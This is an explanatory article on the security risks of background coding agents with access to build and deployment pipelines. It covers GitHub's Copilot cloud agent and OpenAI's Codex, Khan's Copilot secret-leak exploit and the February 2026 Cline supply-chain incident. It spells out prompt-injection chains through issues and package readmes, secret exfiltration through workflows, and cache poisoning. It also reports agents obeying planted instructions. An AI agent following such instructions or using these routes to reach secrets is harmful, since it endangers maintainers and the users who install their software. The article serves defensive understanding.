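# Security risks of background coding agents that can reach build and deployment systems

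## How an agent's change to a repository reaches production

A background coding agent is an AI system that takes a written task, works on a software project on a hosted machine, and proposes a change, without anyone approving its steps along the way. The code-hosting company GitHub sells one called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can research a project, plan a change, write it and upload it before anyone reviews it.

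Many software projects have automation that tests each change, packages it and installs it on live servers, sometimes within minutes. An agent that can edit the project's files can trigger that automation. The result is a service that customers use or a package that people outside the project install on their own machines.

### A small web shop

An online ceramics shop, for example, might have two developers and keep its code in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. The history can split into branches, which are parallel versions that someone can work on without affecting the others. The live site runs from the branch called main. To add gift cards, one developer creates a new branch, changes the files there, pushes (uploads) the branch to GitHub, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch's changes to main. The other developer reads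 the changes and merges them into main.

GitHub's Actions service automates the next steps. It runs workflows, which are files in the repository that specify what to run and which events trigger it. An event can be a push, a new pull request, a set time of day, or a new issue (a bug report or request posted on the project's page). The shop has one workflow that tests every pushed branch and another that builds the site and installs it on the live servers whenever main changes. Engineers call this arrangement a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline.

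Each workflow runs on a machine called a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine that lasts for one run. The runner often needs credentials. The shop stores three as secrets: a key to its hosting account, a key to its payment provider, and a token for publishing a small address-form package that other shops install. GitHub adds a fourth credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, which it creates for each job. This token lets the job act on the repository and expires when the job ends.

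Between the merge and the live site, the shop could place a deployment gate, a check that must pass before the deployment job can run. On GitHub, the gate belongs to an "environment", a named target such as production. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the owner can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and the job cannot access the environment's secrets until one of them approves. Administrators can bypass the gate unless someone turns that option off, and in a two-person firm both people are probably administrators. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* specifies that required reviewers are not available for private repositories on the Free, Pro and Team plans. On the Team plan, the shop can restrict deployment to the main branch but cannot require a person's approval before the deployment job runs, so changes merged to main deploy automatically.

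### An hour alone

Coding assistants that run on a developer's own computer at first required a person to approve each step. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent still asked by default before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers therefore could not start a large task and leave it to run unattended.

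That check was weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected only 3% of individual requests. We can't tell from that number alone whether the requests were harmless or people had stopped reading them. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. A developer at the keyboard can still watch the commands and stop one.

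A background agent works without a developer watching each step. Say one of the shop's developers assigns the gift-card feature at noon and goes to lunch. For an hour the agent reads files, downloads other people's packages, runs tests, and rewrites whatever fails. If it makes a mistake at 12:20, the developer learns of it at one o'clock, and only if the log or the finished change shows it. Several agents may also work at once, and GitHub's beginners' tutorial has the user run two sessions in parallel. According to GitHub's instructions, sessions can also start on a schedule or when someone opens an issue, without a person launching them.

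Leaving an agent unattended is riskier when its machine holds credentials. A long-lived key remains valid throughout an hour-long run, and no one sees the command that uses it. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an attacker who automates the theft can capture and use a GITHUB_TOKEN in fractions of a second. Reviewing the pull request afterwards protects main from bad code, but not from the use of a key stolen during the run.

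### Why a branch gets more trust than a fork

A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account. Anyone can fork a public project, change the copy and send a pull request back, so GitHub treats these requests as untrusted. A workflow that runs on one normally gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains. But only someone with write access can push a branch to the repository itself, and GitHub trusts that branch as it trusts collaborators. The workflows it starts can use the repository's secrets, and their token may have write access.

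Trusting code from anyone who can push to the repository was a sensible rule for people, because those who could push were colleagues and the code was presumably their own work. An agent pushes with a colleague's permissions, but its code depends on everything it has recently read. Some of that may come from people who can't push to the repository themselves, such as a customer's bug report or the readme file of a downloaded package.

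When a workflow uses its GITHUB_TOKEN to open a pull request, GitHub holds the resulting workflow runs until someone with write access approves them. If the automation uses an app's token or a personal token instead, the runs start at once, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*. Two agents that open identical pull requests can therefore differ considerably in what they can reach, depending on which credential their owner set up.

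GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, but it supplies them when the trigger is the pull_request_target event. This is safe as long as the workflow runs only code from main. Developers often have the workflow fetch and run the fork's code instead, a mistake known as a "pwn request". GitHub set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking the event by default in public repositories that have no policy. The default does not cover private repositories like the shop's.

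### Six routes to production

The simplest route is a merge. The agent opens a pull request, a developer merges it into the main branch, and the deployment workflow releases the change to production. Security depends on the developer's review. If the organization lets a bot merge any pull request that passes the tests, the change can reach production without anyone reviewing it.

Code on a pushed branch can gain access to secrets before anyone merges it. A workflow that runs on pushes runs for every branch unless its author adds a filter. The shop's test workflow runs this way, and the developers gave it the payment provider's key so that the checkout tests would work. Because the tests are files in the branch, the agent's unreviewed code runs on a machine that holds the key. GitHub masks secrets in the logs but warns that masking is not a true security boundary, since code on the runner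 can disguise a secret or send it somewhere else.

An agent can also edit a workflow file. Workflow files are stored in the repository, and for an ordinary pull request GitHub runs the version in the proposed merge, so an edited workflow can run before anyone has accepted the edit. A user with write access, or an agent whose credential allows such edits, can therefore use a secret that the old workflow never used or raise the permissions of the GITHUB_TOKEN. In the conference talk *Not So Secret*, Alavidze (2025) demonstrated live that anyone with write access can extract all of a repository's general secrets, whatever rules protect the main branch. Those rules restrict what enters main but not what a workflow does from another branch, so secrets are better protected behind a deployment gate.

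An agent with a cloud or registry credential in its environment can bypass the repository. If a developer gives it a hosting key to look at the test server, and that key also opens the live server, the agent can change the live site with no pull request or gate in between. With the publishing token, it could release a new version of the address-form package to every shop that uses it. The key's permissions determine what the agent can do, whatever the developer's purpose in sharing it. GitHub advises against ever using its older "classic" personal access tokens in workflows, because they reach all the owner's own repositories and those of every organization the owner can access. Some teams store no cloud key and instead let the workflow exchange an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of its identity, for temporary access. This leaves less to steal, but a job allowed to make the exchange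 can still do so while an agent is running inside it.

An agent can also affect production through state shared between pipeline runs, which is harder to see. Pipelines save time by keeping files from one run for the next, and the shop's cache holds its downloaded packages. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow that finds no matching cache on its own branch falls back on the one from main. If a run with few privileges can alter main's cache, a later deployment will restore the altered files and execute them with access to production secrets. This attack, called cache poisoning, was part of the February 2026 incident at Cline, the maker of a coding agent. In June 2026, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a fix for a common form of it. Workflows that outsiders can trigger, and that run in main's context, can now read main's cache but not write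 to it. Scheduled workflows can still write to it, so if the shop has an agent review the day's bug reports in a scheduled workflow every night, that agent's job can write to the cache that the next morning's deployment restores. A runner that the shop owns and reuses creates a similar risk, because one job may pick up files that an earlier job left on the disk.

In the last route, the agent works inside the pipeline from the start. AI companies publish ready-made components, called actions, that run an agent as one step of a workflow, typically to review pull requests or sort incoming issues. Such an agent may inherit the workflow's files, token permissions and outside credentials (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*). Anthropic's action alone appeared in about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September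 2026 (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026, *GitInject*). Checks on who may trigger an agent seem much rarer. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions in the AI category and found that 21 offered an explicit check. That ratio somewhat overstates how rare they are, because only 160 of the 1,033 were agents with the power to act, and 301 used no language model.

### Prompt injection, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

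An outsider without access to the repository can try to use any of these routes through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent follows them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes the weakness to how language models take their input. The owner's instructions and the text of a web page end up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to break its own rules and any embarrassment falls mostly on the vendor.

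In 2026 Microsoft's threat researchers described an attack attempt they had seen in a copy of a large documentation project. A bot read each new issue and had tools to search the files, read them and open a pull request. Someone posted an issue that looked like a request for "diagnostic telemetry" but was a list of instructions for the bot. The bot followed them and proposed a page with an invisible image tag that would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing on the copy, and the page would have done harm only after a merge. Even so, anyone who could open an issue could use the bot to propose malicious code without write access.

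Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an attacker can steal data by planting text that an agent reads. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The shop's gift-card agent meets all three conditions if it holds the payment key, reads customers' issues, and can send web requests.

Theft is only part of the worry for a deployment pipeline, though. An agent that puts a sabotaged release on the live site has harmed the shop without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes this in. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

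- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium browser programmers, under which code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

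Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A reliable defence of this kind did not look close in late 2025. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses the rule alongside a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

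Background agents fit poorly under Meta's rule. Meta partly acknowledges this, listing background processes among the uses that will be difficult to fit because human approval there is disruptive or ineffective. Pushing a branch changes state, so the agent already has property C, and its owner has to give up either A (reading untrusted input) or B (access to secrets and sensitive systems). Meta's example of an internal coding agent keeps its access to production systems and filters what it reads by author. An owner could instead let the agent read anything and keep all secrets away from it. But if a branch it pushes triggers a workflow that holds keys, the agent effectively has property B even with no key on its own machine. An owner who counts only the credentials in the agent's environment will miss this access.

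In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to the rule because an agent that combines untrusted input with the power to change state can do damage even without sensitive access. That seems right for the shop. An agent with no access to secrets could follow a planted instruction to add a harmful line to a long pull request, and a tired reviewer could merge it.

### Attack, error and faulty code

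An attacker can steer an agent through prompt injection, but an agent can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to delete test orders might delete live ones because the two databases have similar names and its key works for both. An agent that does exactly what the developer asked can still write faulty code, such as code that lets a customer redeem a gift card twice. If neither the tests nor the reviewer catches the bug, it can reach production.

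These problems need different remedies. Meta states that the Rule of Two is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and points to a separate tool for insecure code. Filtering what the agent reads may keep an attacker out, but it does not protect the live orders from the agent's own mistakes. Taking away the production key helps against both attacks and mistakes, but it does not stop the gift card error, which reaches customers through an ordinary merge. Only better tests or more careful review would catch that error, as with code written by a person.

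A single case can have more than one cause. In the documentation project, the attacker's instructions led the bot to propose code with a flaw. Someone who later found the flaw without seeing the issue that prompted it could easily attribute it to carelessness by the bot.

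## What hosted coding agents can reach by default

How far an attack or mistake can get depends first on the limits the vendor sets for its agent. GitHub sets quite a few for Copilot cloud agent. Some are fixed, such as the ban on merging its own work. Administrators can loosen others, usually to save time, and a few of those settings matter a great deal for the pipeline. The ceramics shop's gift-card task is subject to these limits in order.

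### Who can start the agent

GitHub enables Copilot cloud agent by default on paid individual plans, but on Business and Enterprise plans it is off until an administrator enables it. An administrator can also opt out a single repository.

Once the agent is on, only people with write access to the repository can give it work. The shop's developer opens an issue describing the gift cards and assigns it to Copilot. GitHub never shows the agent comments from people without write access. It also removes hidden text, such as notes in an issue's source that a browser does not display but a model would read.

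These rules control who can start the agent, but someone else may have written the task. In a public project, a stranger can write an issue that a maintainer then assigns to the agent. Strangers cannot open issues in a private repository like the shop's, but text they wrote can still end up in one. GitHub gives the example of a company that tracks bugs with Sentry, which files new errors as issues for developers to assign to Copilot. An error report may well contain whatever the customer typed just before the failure.

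An automation starts the agent without anyone assigning it a task. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, it can run hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opens an issue, opens a pull request or adds commits (saved changes) to a pull request. GitHub added comments as a trigger in August (GitHub, 2026). Automations work only in private repositories and "internal" ones, which are open to a company's own staff. By default, they ignore events from people without write access, but a user can turn this filter off.

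Anyone with write access can create an automation and choose its tools, which might let it push changes or only label issues. GitHub does not store automations in the repository, so the team doesn't see their instructions in a pull request. In the June 2026 version, even a repository administrator could not see a colleague's automation, only the sessions it started. GitHub has since begun to roll out shared automations. An administrator would have to infer from a private automation's sessions whether it responds to outsiders.

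### What the agent finds on its machine

For the gift-card task, GitHub starts a temporary machine on its Actions service. Before the agent begins, the machine runs the project's setup steps, which are defined in a workflow file and typically install the packages the project depends on. If one step fails, GitHub skips the rest and starts the agent anyway, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. A team that uses a late setup step to apply a security restriction therefore cannot count on that step having run.

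The setup steps use a GITHUB_TOKEN with whatever permissions the developers wrote into the setup file. The agent uses a separate token, which by default works only in the repository where the agent is running. Anyone with write access can edit the setup file unless the owner requires a particular team to approve changes to it.

The agent cannot read the shop's payment key, hosting key or publishing token, because all three are Actions secrets. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes a separate store, Agents secrets, and the agent receives only the secrets an administrator puts there. It receives them on every task as environment variables, which the programs it runs can read.

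This is a good default, but an administrator can easily undo it while trying to fix a problem. For example, if the agent keeps failing because it cannot install one of the shop's private packages, the administrator might copy a registry token into the Agents store. The installation then works, but if that token can also publish packages, the agent can now publish them too.

Since May 2026, an organization owner can set a secret once and share it with selected repositories, all private ones, or every repository in the organization. This is tempting for larger organizations because it avoids duplicating settings, as GitHub notes in *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). But if the owner shares a secret with every repository, a key that one project needs is also on the machine of an agent reading strangers' issues in another.

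Administrators can also connect the agent to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, small programs that pass requests between an agent and a service such as Sentry. GitHub lets an administrator reserve a secret for these servers by starting its name with a set prefix, which keeps the secret out of the agent's ordinary environment. Administrators still have to place some trust in the server itself. In GitHub's Sentry example, the configuration fetches the latest published version of the server and gives it the Sentry token, so if someone published a malicious version, it would receive the token in the next session.

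### What the firewall covers

By default, a firewall limits Copilot cloud agent's internet access. The firewall always permits the GitHub addresses that Copilot needs. It also permits a recommended list of other sites, mainly package registries for popular programming languages, operating systems and containers. If the agent tries to reach anything else, the firewall blocks the request, and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

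A planted instruction to send the shop's code to an unknown server would therefore probably fail, and the developers would learn of the attempt. But GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. The firewall also applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, so it does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps.

Installing a package often runs code that the package's author wrote. During setup, that code runs on a machine that has the Agents secrets and no firewall, so a malicious package could steal the secrets before the agent reads anything, without any prompt injection.

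The permitted sites are another weak point. Public registries accept uploads from anyone who opens an account, so an agent that can download packages from a registry may also be able to send data to it. Administrators can permit more sites by adding a domain, which lets the agent reach every page on it and its subdomains, or a full URL, which lets the agent reach only that path and the paths below it.

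By default, each repository's administrators can allow more sites through the firewall or turn it off. With the firewall off, the agent can connect to any host. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (April 2026), an organization's owner can now take this control away from them, but has to choose to do so. GitHub says a separate policy, "Copilot can search the web", has no effect on the cloud agent's internet access.

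Some teams have to do without the firewall because it does not work on Windows or on self-hosted runners, which are machines the customer supplies. GitHub blocks the agent from self-hosted runners until someone disables the firewall. It tells these customers to build their own network controls and to use each runner for only one job. Companies often choose their own runners so that the agent can reach internal systems. An administrator who disables the firewall on such a runner without adding those controls gives the agent both an open connection to the internet and a route into the company's network.

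GitHub has also added a second, lighter environment for the agent, a "cloud sandbox" whose sessions a user can leave and resume. The network protections there are less clear. According to GitHub's firewall page, the firewall applies only to the Actions environment, but GitHub describes the sandbox's policies as sharing the cloud agent's configuration. An administrator who relies on the firewall should test whether it works in a sandbox session.

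### When the agent's code starts to run

GitHub's Copilot agent can push to only one branch. GitHub normally creates a new branch for it, but if a developer mentions Copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch instead. It cannot run Git commands directly, and the repository's branch protections apply to it as they do to people.

Before the agent finishes, GitHub scans the code for common security flaws and for passwords or keys left in the files, compares new packages with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and has a second Copilot product review the result. The agent then tries to fix any problems found. A repository administrator can turn off the checks to make the agent faster. The checks are useful, but they look for familiar patterns and may miss a bug that lets a customer redeem a gift card twice.

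The most important limit for the pipeline is that when Copilot pushes a branch, GitHub holds the workflows until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". If a colleague pushed the same branch, the shop's test workflow would start immediately, with access to the payment key.

Clicking the button runs the agent's code with the payment key present, so the developer needs to read the change first, however tempting it is to see whether the tests pass before spending time on the code. GitHub advises particular attention to edits in the folder of workflow files. In the shop's case, the developer needs to check the rest of the change too, because a harmful line in a test file would run with the same key.

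Since March 2026, a repository administrator has been able to remove the hold. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for a person slows the feedback on whether Copilot's work passes its tests. GitHub's documentation warns that, with the setting on, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. If the shop turned it on, it would lose most of the benefit of the separate secrets store.

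A team that changes only one of these settings still has a human check. If an automation accepts events from outsiders, someone still has to approve the workflows, and if an administrator removes the hold on workflows, someone still assigns each task. If the team changes both, a person with no write access can open an issue that leads the agent to write code, and GitHub runs that code with the repository's secrets before anyone has looked at the issue or the code. The people who make the two changes may not know about each other's change, since any developer can create the automation but only an administrator can remove the hold.

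### Who approves and merges the work

Copilot submits the gift-card feature as a draft pull request. It cannot mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The developer who requested the work cannot approve the pull request either, which prevents them from using the agent to write a change and then approving it as if a colleague had written it. Likewise, the creator of an automation cannot approve the pull requests it produces.

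In the two-person shop, the other developer therefore has to approve the change if the repository requires approvals. If it does not, the ban has little effect, and the developer who assigned the task can presumably merge the result alone.

GitHub recently made it possible to meet the approval rule without a second person. Its review product, Copilot code review, previously only commented on pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature in September that also lets Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

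GitHub's announcement leaves open whether Copilot code review can approve pull requests that Copilot cloud agent wrote. If it can, and the shop requires one approval, the developer who assigned the gift cards could merge them with no other person involved. A second model's review is a poor substitute for a second person's against prompt injection, because the reviewing model reads text from the same repository and pull request, where an attacker can also plant instructions for it. It may well catch other flaws that a tired colleague would miss.

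### How Khan got Copilot to leak secrets

GitHub's hold on workflows had a gap when the agent launched in preview on May 19, 2025. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported it two days later and published the details in January 2026. The attack in Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* (2026) required only a GitHub account and a maintainer willing to assign a stranger's feature request to Copilot.

The attacker opens an issue with a reasonable request on a public project. The maintainer reads it, finds nothing wrong and assigns it to Copilot. In the seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker edits it to add further instructions. Once Copilot has read them, the attacker restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit, so the maintainer can't see from the issue what Copilot read. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the text changes between the maintainer's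 check and Copilot's use of it.

In Khan's demonstration, the extra instructions were placed in a web link and asked Copilot for a workflow that would pass the repository's secrets to a component Khan controlled. Copilot wrote the workflow and pushed it to its branch. GitHub held the runs that Copilot triggered, as intended, but not runs that other people triggered. An attacker could open a pull request from a fork against Copilot's branch, and GitHub would run the new workflow at once. Because the workflow used the pull_request_target event, GitHub supplied the secrets. The attacker obtained all the secrets available to the repository and a GITHUB_TOKEN with full write access.

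GitHub addressed the worst part within two days of the report by stopping pull_request_target from starting workflows for pull requests aimed at a branch that Copilot had created. In July it closed the gap that let an attacker swap the text. In December it changed pull_request_target for everyone, so that the event runs only the version of a workflow on the default branch, usually main.

Khan writes that users of the agent no longer face this attack. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the flaw behind it a few days after Khan did, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find. Khan reported a second flaw on May 22, 2025, and it was still present on December 2. Khan withheld the details of that flaw when publishing in January because GitHub had not fixed it.

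Khan's more lasting criticism is that GitHub did not restrict Copilot's workflows the way it had restricted those of Dependabot, its existing bot for proposing package updates. GitHub treats Dependabot's pull requests as risky because they bring in other people's code, so the workflows they start get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets. For Copilot, GitHub let the workflows run with full privileges and relied on a person's approval to keep them safe. One careless click can therefore expose everything the workflow holds, whereas it would expose little under Dependabot's restrictions.

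Khan also predicted that developers would tire of pressing the button and automate it. Two months after the article appeared, GitHub added the setting that makes such automation unnecessary.

### OpenAI's Codex in the cloud

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also run on OpenAI's machines, where its defaults are stricter than Copilot's in two respects. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup script first installs what the project needs, with access to the internet and any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. The table compares the two products as their vendors document them.

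| | Copilot cloud agent | Codex in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Internet during setup | Outside the firewall | Full access |
| Internet while the agent works | GitHub's own addresses and a list of package sources | Off |
| Traffic that escapes the network control | Setup steps and MCP servers | None: all outbound traffic passes through OpenAI's proxy |
| Secrets during setup | Agents secrets | Secrets configured for the environment |
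| Secrets while the agent works | The same Agents secrets | Removed |

Codex has the safer arrangement while the agent is working. Secrets have already been removed, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal them, and with the network off the agent could not send them anywhere. This is less convenient, because an agent that discovers halfway through the gift-card task that it needs another package cannot download it, whereas Copilot usually can.

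The setup phase is about equally exposed in both products, because it installs packages from strangers while secrets and internet access are available. A careless setup script can also leave a secret exposed in the second phase. If the script writes a token to a settings file so the package manager can log in, that copy may stay on the disk after OpenAI removes the original.

On the Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to a Codex environment shares its cache, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. A malicious package that one developer's setup leaves in the cache could therefore end up in a colleague's task.

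Many customers will want their agents to have internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks, and recommends allowing only the sites and types of web request that the task needs. OpenAI offers a list of allowed sites called Common Dependencies. The security company PromptArmor warns that this list still leaves several ways for data to get out, and that thefts researchers have demonstrated still work. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such warnings, but one would expect this problem with any list that includes sites where the public can upload files. GitHub's recommended list has the same weakness in principle.

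Codex has weaker safeguards than Copilot after code is pushed. In January 2026 Khan pointed out that GitHub did not let other companies' apps use the blanket hold on workflows it had built for its own agent. Workflows start immediately when an app uses its own token, so a customer who chose Codex for its more restricted machine could have less supervision over the code Codex sends to the pipeline. Khan considered this unfair to competitors, and it is also a security problem for their customers.

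The same agent can have different limits depending on which service hosts it. GitHub offers Codex as a third-party agent within its own service, where the session can run on GitHub's or the customer's runners. A team that has read OpenAI's description of its containers should check whether its developers are using Codex through OpenAI or GitHub.

### Why a sandbox is not enough

Most of these limits concern the agent's machine, which vendors often describe as a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can do little harm. A sandbox nearly eliminates some of the dangers of leaving an agent alone, but not all of them. If the agent deletes every file it can find at 12:20, the shop loses a temporary machine and half an hour of work. The agent cannot delete the live orders because it does not have the key to them.

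But the agent writes code that will be used elsewhere. Suppose the shop gives the gift-card task to Codex, with the internet off and no secrets configured. One of the packages installed during setup has a readme with a planted instruction to add a small "compatibility fix" to the checkout tests, and the agent follows it. The fix can't steal anything useful from the agent's machine. But when the branch is pushed to GitHub, the test workflow runs the fix on a runner that has both the payment key and an internet connection, so the fix could send the key to an attacker.

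The sandbox worked as intended in this example, as it did in Khan's attack, where the secrets came from a runner and were never on Copilot's own machine. A stronger sandbox would not have changed either outcome. The payment key would have been safer if it had not been available to the test workflow, or if someone had read the tests before the workflow ran.

The planted lines could instead go into the shop's own code rather than its tests, and reach the live servers when the branch is merged. They might run even earlier, on the other developer's laptop, because careful reviewers often download a branch to try it out. The laptop probably has no firewall like the one GitHub puts around the agent, and it may well hold the developer's own credentials for the hosting account.

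## The Cline incident of February 2026

On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding tool that programmers install on their machines. The credential probably came from an attack on an AI agent that answered bug reports in Cline's pipeline. The agent could not change Cline's code and had no publishing credentials, but it shared storage with a workflow that had them.

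Cline is an open-source coding agent made by a company of the same name. Developers can add it as an extension to a code editor such as VS Code, or install a command-line version from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The company had recently celebrated five million installs. Many users let the extension update itself, so anyone who could publish an update under Cline's name could run code on a very large number of programmers' computers.

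### An agent that strangers could instruct

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Claude looked through the code and wrote a first response, which saved the maintainers time. Adnan Khan, who had found the flaw in Copilot's workflow hold the year before, noticed the new workflow within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an attacker could use an issue to get Cline's publishing tokens.

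The maintainers had set the workflow to respond to any GitHub user, including people without write access. They had also given Claude a shell, so it could run any command on the runner. The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, so anyone who opened an issue could attempt a prompt injection.

Khan tested the weakness on a mirror, a separate copy of the repository. The title of the test issue looked like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed the package in every attempt. The installation ran a script included in the package before Claude could inspect it.

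The package's address also looked trustworthy because it contained the name of Cline's repository. GitHub lets people reach a commit in a fork through the original project's address, even after the owner deletes the fork, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). An attacker could therefore put the script in a fork and give Claude an address that seemed to belong to Cline.

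### From the bug reports to the nightly release

An attacker who got this far could run code on the triage runner but could do little else. The GITHUB_TOKEN there could only read the repository's code and write to issues, and the only other secret the attacker could reach was the API key for Claude. GitHub also discards the machine after each run, so the attacker needed to leave behind something that a more privileged workflow would use.

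Cline had such a workflow. At about 2 a.m. UTC it published a nightly release, a preview of the latest work for people willing to try it early. To save time, it kept its installed packages in GitHub's cache and restored them the next night. Workflows that run on the same branch share GitHub's cache, and both the triage workflow and the nightly release ran on main. A workflow can use the cache even if its file never mentions caching, so a maintainer reading the triage file would have found no sign of a connection to the release.

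To replace the nightly release's cached packages, the attacker first had to get GitHub to delete them. GitHub does not allow changes to a saved cache entry, and the triage workflow lacked permission to delete one. But when a repository's cache exceeds its limit, 10 GB by default, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused for longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real packages, then save altered packages under the same names.

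A recent change at GitHub had made this much quicker. GitHub used to remove excess cache entries once a day. According to GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025), it would start removing them every hour in November 2025, but Khan and Cline both describe the removal as immediate. Khan says the change let an attacker empty and refill the cache within minutes, during a single run of the triage workflow. Khan had already released Cacheract, an open-source tool that automates the process.

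The attacker also needed the right names for the altered entries. Cline's nightly workflow built each name from the runner's operating system and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that lists the project's packages. Since that file is public, anyone could calculate the name. GitHub restores whatever files it finds under that name without checking that they match the listed packages. In its documentation, GitHub tells developers to treat restored files as untrusted input.

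The nightly workflow would restore the altered packages at 2 a.m. and run the attacker's code. Its runner had three publishing tokens, one for npm and one for each of two editor extension marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX.

### Why the nightly tokens could publish production versions

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. If the nightly tokens had been limited to nightly versions, an attacker could have harmed only the people who chose to install previews.

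Each of the three tokens in the nightly workflow could also publish a production release. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under a single package.

Someone with one of these tokens could also bypass Cline's approval rule, which applied to its workflow on GitHub. A person with the npm token can upload a package from any computer. npm checks that the token is valid but cannot check whether a maintainer approved the package on GitHub.

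Read-only access to the code worked as intended. When Cline later audited its main branch, it found no unauthorized commits. But the attacker did not need to change the repository, because anyone who can publish a package can change its contents just before uploading it.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, the triage agent seemed to have no sensitive access apart from the Anthropic key, but the cache gave it a path to all three publishing tokens.

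### An unanswered report and a failed rotation

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Another researcher tried to help by contacting the Cline team on the chat service Discord. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on January 8 and to the chief executive on January 18 but got no answer. A last email on February 7 received only a ticket number in reply.

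Khan published the findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Disabling the triage workflow alone would have stopped the attack for the time being, so Cline could presumably have done this just as quickly on January 1. The company later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

By then someone may already have used the flaw. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly runs failed when the cleanup step at the end of the job stopped without producing any output, which very rarely happens in normal use. Khan's tool Cacheract hides its code in that step and causes this failure when its change to the step goes wrong. Khan concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, perhaps with Cacheract.

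On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the warning on. The next day Cline replied that it had replaced all three publishing tokens and revoked the old ones. It had also audited its releases up to February 9 and found no unauthorized ones.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the exposed npm token still worked because staff had deleted the wrong one on February 9. They checked the npm page where an organization manages its tokens, but it did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones. Testing the exposed token against npm would have revealed the mistake.

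The anonymous email gave Cline a second chance to find the error. Cline later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

### The release of February 17

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, 2.2.3, but the publisher had added an instruction that made npm also install OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent with no connection to Cline.

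The security company StepSecurity monitors npm for suspicious releases, and its system flagged this one 14 minutes after publication. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that, besides the new instruction, the version stood out because a user account had published it directly, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's GitHub workflow. It also lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to the source code and workflow run that produced it.

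Version 2.3.0 nonetheless remained current for about eight hours. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). It also revoked the correct token.

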